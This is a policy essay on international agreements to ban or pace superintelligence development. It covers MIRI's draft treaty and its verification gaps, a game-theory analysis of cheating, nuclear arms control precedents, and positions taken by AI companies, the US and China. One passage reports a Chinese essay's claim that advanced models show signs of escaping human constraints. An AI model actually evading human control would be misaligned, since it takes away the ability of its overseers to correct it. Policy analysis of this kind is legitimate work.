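- **Research.** Countries ban or monitor work on more efficient training, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.
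- **Enforcement.** Sanctions come first. As a last resort, a country may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of anyone trying to build superintelligence, and the other members agree not to retaliate.

A country can leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it must first give up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview them and monitor where they work. It would still be hard to decide which research to ban, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how inspectors could check such a ban, leaves that question open.

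The treaty's rule for inspecting suspected secret sites looks like a serious weakness. An inspection requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would be suspicious, but the treaty is weakest against the two countries most able to cheat.

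The draft is also starting to look out of date. Scher and colleagues allowed people to keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. By late 2026 they were doing so. Controlling the use of a model is much harder than controlling its training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a cheap disk, and no country can prove that it has deleted every copy. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model.

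Critics fear that a long ban would need a worldwide police state. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but argue that the current path is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, perhaps no more than ten people. This reply is a little awkward, since they also doubt that anyone can align a superintelligence soon. How much surveillance a ban would need depends on how well its restrictions on research work. A free society can monitor large data centres and a few thousand specialists, but probably not every home computer, which a ban would require if algorithms kept improving at close to the present rate.

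### Whether states would risk their own destruction

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a country whose leaders understood the threat would have no reason to cheat on a ban, because building a superintelligence would kill them too. They give the example of North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, since nobody wins a nuclear war.

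They concede that a reckless state might go ahead if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and a 5% chance of extinction. A somewhat higher estimate of the risk could change that decision. Suppose a leader values winning the race at 100 points and extinction at −1,000. With a 5% chance of extinction, the expected value of a secret attempt is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 points, so it looks attractive. With a 10% chance, the expected value is 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 1,000 = −10 points, so the leader would prefer that nobody tried.

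But this assumes that everyone else holds back. If the leader expects a rival to build the superintelligence anyway, and values a rival's victory at −50 points, waiting is worth 0.9 × (−50) − 100 = −145 points. Racing is then much better, although the leader thinks it has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Understanding the danger is therefore enough only if leaders are almost certain of disaster, because then it hardly matters who builds the system first. If they think disaster is less likely, they also need good evidence that their rivals have stopped.

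This is why Scher and colleagues put so much effort into verification. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade governments to act. That risk may persuade them to sign, but the calculation suggests it won't keep them from cheating if they suspect each other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust if each side is confident enough that the other is also under restraint. That is a more realistic aim, though Gan's model suggests that this confidence may become harder to secure every month.

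### What arms control suggests

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can make detailed agreements and check that each side keeps them. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement.

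START also shows that such agreements may not last. It had a term of 15 years, and either side could leave with six months' notice. Russia suspended its participation in the eventual successor, New START, in 2023 while that treaty was still in force, accusing the United States of breaking the rules.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has probably kept many countries from building nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built them, while North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. Most people would call this a fairly good record, because the world has survived a few extra nuclear powers. The same record would be disastrous for superintelligence if a single one could kill everyone. Still, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's website, another eighty years like those since the first atomic bomb "might well be enough". That would be a long time for safety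 research, but an agreement would be harder to maintain if AGI became ten times easier to build every year, which did not happen with nuclear weapons.

Negotiations can also be slow. Governments held UN talks on autonomous weapons for 13 years before deciding, in Geneva on 21 November 2026, to start drafting rules. According to The Science Diplomat, experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If AGI is only a few years away, an agreement that takes this long will arrive too late, just as a proof would.

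Frightened governments can act faster. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But they could still test underground, so they gave up much less than a country would by stopping AI development.

### Where companies and governments stand

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

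Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in November with proposals for American law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the second essay's five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

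Amodei opposes a general pause, which the November essay calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China. This is close to what MIRI wants, so the disagreement is partly about whether such a pause is achievable.

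Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland wants the United States to pause first to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. One company can do little alone. The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

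According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI also wants AI companies to agree on how far their systems may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before passing each new level. "Prove" here presumably doesn't mean prove mathematically.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It has not become law, and an American law could not bind China.

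Official Chinese warnings have become stronger. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

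The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to talk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up the channel when they met in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that a meeting was due by November. But both leaders rejected calls to slow development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). That week, other world leaders at the UN called for the AI race to slow down. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but said the situation required practical solutions.

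Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop. Both governments now discuss the danger much more openly, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build.

### How research and an agreement could help each other

An agreement would give researchers more time. On the median expert forecasts in the previous section, research that finished in 2065 would have a 40% chance of being done before AGI is built. If an agreement delayed AGI by fifteen years, that chance would rise to 60%, the same as for research that finished in 2050 with no delay. If the agreement had an even chance of causing that delay, the overall chance would rise to 50%.

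The draft treaty would probably allow most research on provable safety. People could still run existing models, which can write proofs millions of lines long. But training a much better theorem prover might exceed the treaty's limits, and an advance in automated reasoning could count as forbidden progress towards superintelligence.

Proofs could also help inspectors, such as an American who needs to know that the chips in a Chinese data centre run only approved models. Scher and colleagues would rely on people and cameras at first because chip owners could probably get around today's software controls. If the control software came with a proof that it rejects every unapproved program, each government could check the proof with its own proof checker, without having to trust the other's engineers. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips matched the design in the proof and look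 for secret data centres, which the proof would not cover.

In Gan's model, safety research prolongs the agreement by making cooperation more valuable and a secret restart less tempting. If both countries do the same amount of this research during the pause and can verify each other's work, cooperation lasts until about month 26 instead of month 19.

Research may also be the only way to end the agreement safely. MIRI's treaty has no time limit but is meant to last only until the danger has passed. Possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the field's methods work. People could argue about those conditions for a long time. A theorem with a stated bound on risk would be a clearer test, although they would still have to agree on its specification and world model.

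*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) combines the two ideas by proposing that countries treat AGI like a new drug or a nuclear reactor, which nobody may sell or run until it meets a numerical safety standard. American regulators, for instance, require the risk of a reactor meltdown to be below one in a million per year. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a similar guarantee, while work on controllable AI tools continued. Tegmark expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then work together to impose them on everyone else. This would amount to a ban that a proof could lift. It needs no treaty at the start, but it still depends on the United States and China each believing that an AGI not proven safe would be a disaster for them.

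### Who would have to use the proof

A way to make AGI provably safe would protect the world only if nearly everyone who can build AGI used it. If there are 20 such developers and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 36%. The calculation is the same whether the rule is "don't build AGI" or "don't build AGI without a proof".

The second rule should be easier to accept. A ban requires honest developers to give up AGI altogether, and a cheat could gain a power nobody else has. Once provable safety exists, honest developers give up only the extra time and money the proof takes. Few will be tempted to skip a proof that takes a month, but if it takes five years, or if the proven system is much less capable, the temptation will be almost as strong as under a ban.

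Cheating might also be harder to detect. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP needs many chips and a lot of electricity, but from outside the building an unproven AGI looks the same as a proven one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only proved code, but this needs nearly every maker of powerful chips to cooperate. MIRI's treaty covers only clusters above a certain size, so it would be less intrusive in that respect.

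Anyone who dismisses a ban as politically unrealistic therefore can't assume that the whole world will adopt a proof. ARIA faced this problem when it concluded that international consensus on its gatekeeper had become less likely to arrive in time. Even a weak agreement negotiated now could provide the inspectors, chip registers and habits of cooperation that a rule about proofs would need later.

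### Not enough, but possibly worth seeking

The objections to an agreement are good reasons not to rely on one, but people sometimes treat them as reasons not to try. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of extinction from AGI is 20% without an agreement and 5% with one that holds, and that serious diplomacy has a one in four chance of producing such an agreement. The diplomacy would probably fail, but attempting it would still reduce the risk by a quarter of 15 percentage points, or 3.75 points, compared with 0.3 points for the research programme in the previous section's example.

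The attempt could also do harm. Countries that kept to the agreement might fall behind one that cheated. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, and a long ban would delay medicines and other benefits. If these dangers added more than 3.75 points to the risk, seeking the agreement would be a mistake. They are a reason to design the agreement with better inspections and strict conditions for using force, and perhaps to begin with steps that are useful on their own, such as registering large chip clusters.

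In the example, an average risk of 16.25% remains after the diplomacy. Most of it comes from the three in four cases where the agreement fails and people would need some other protection.
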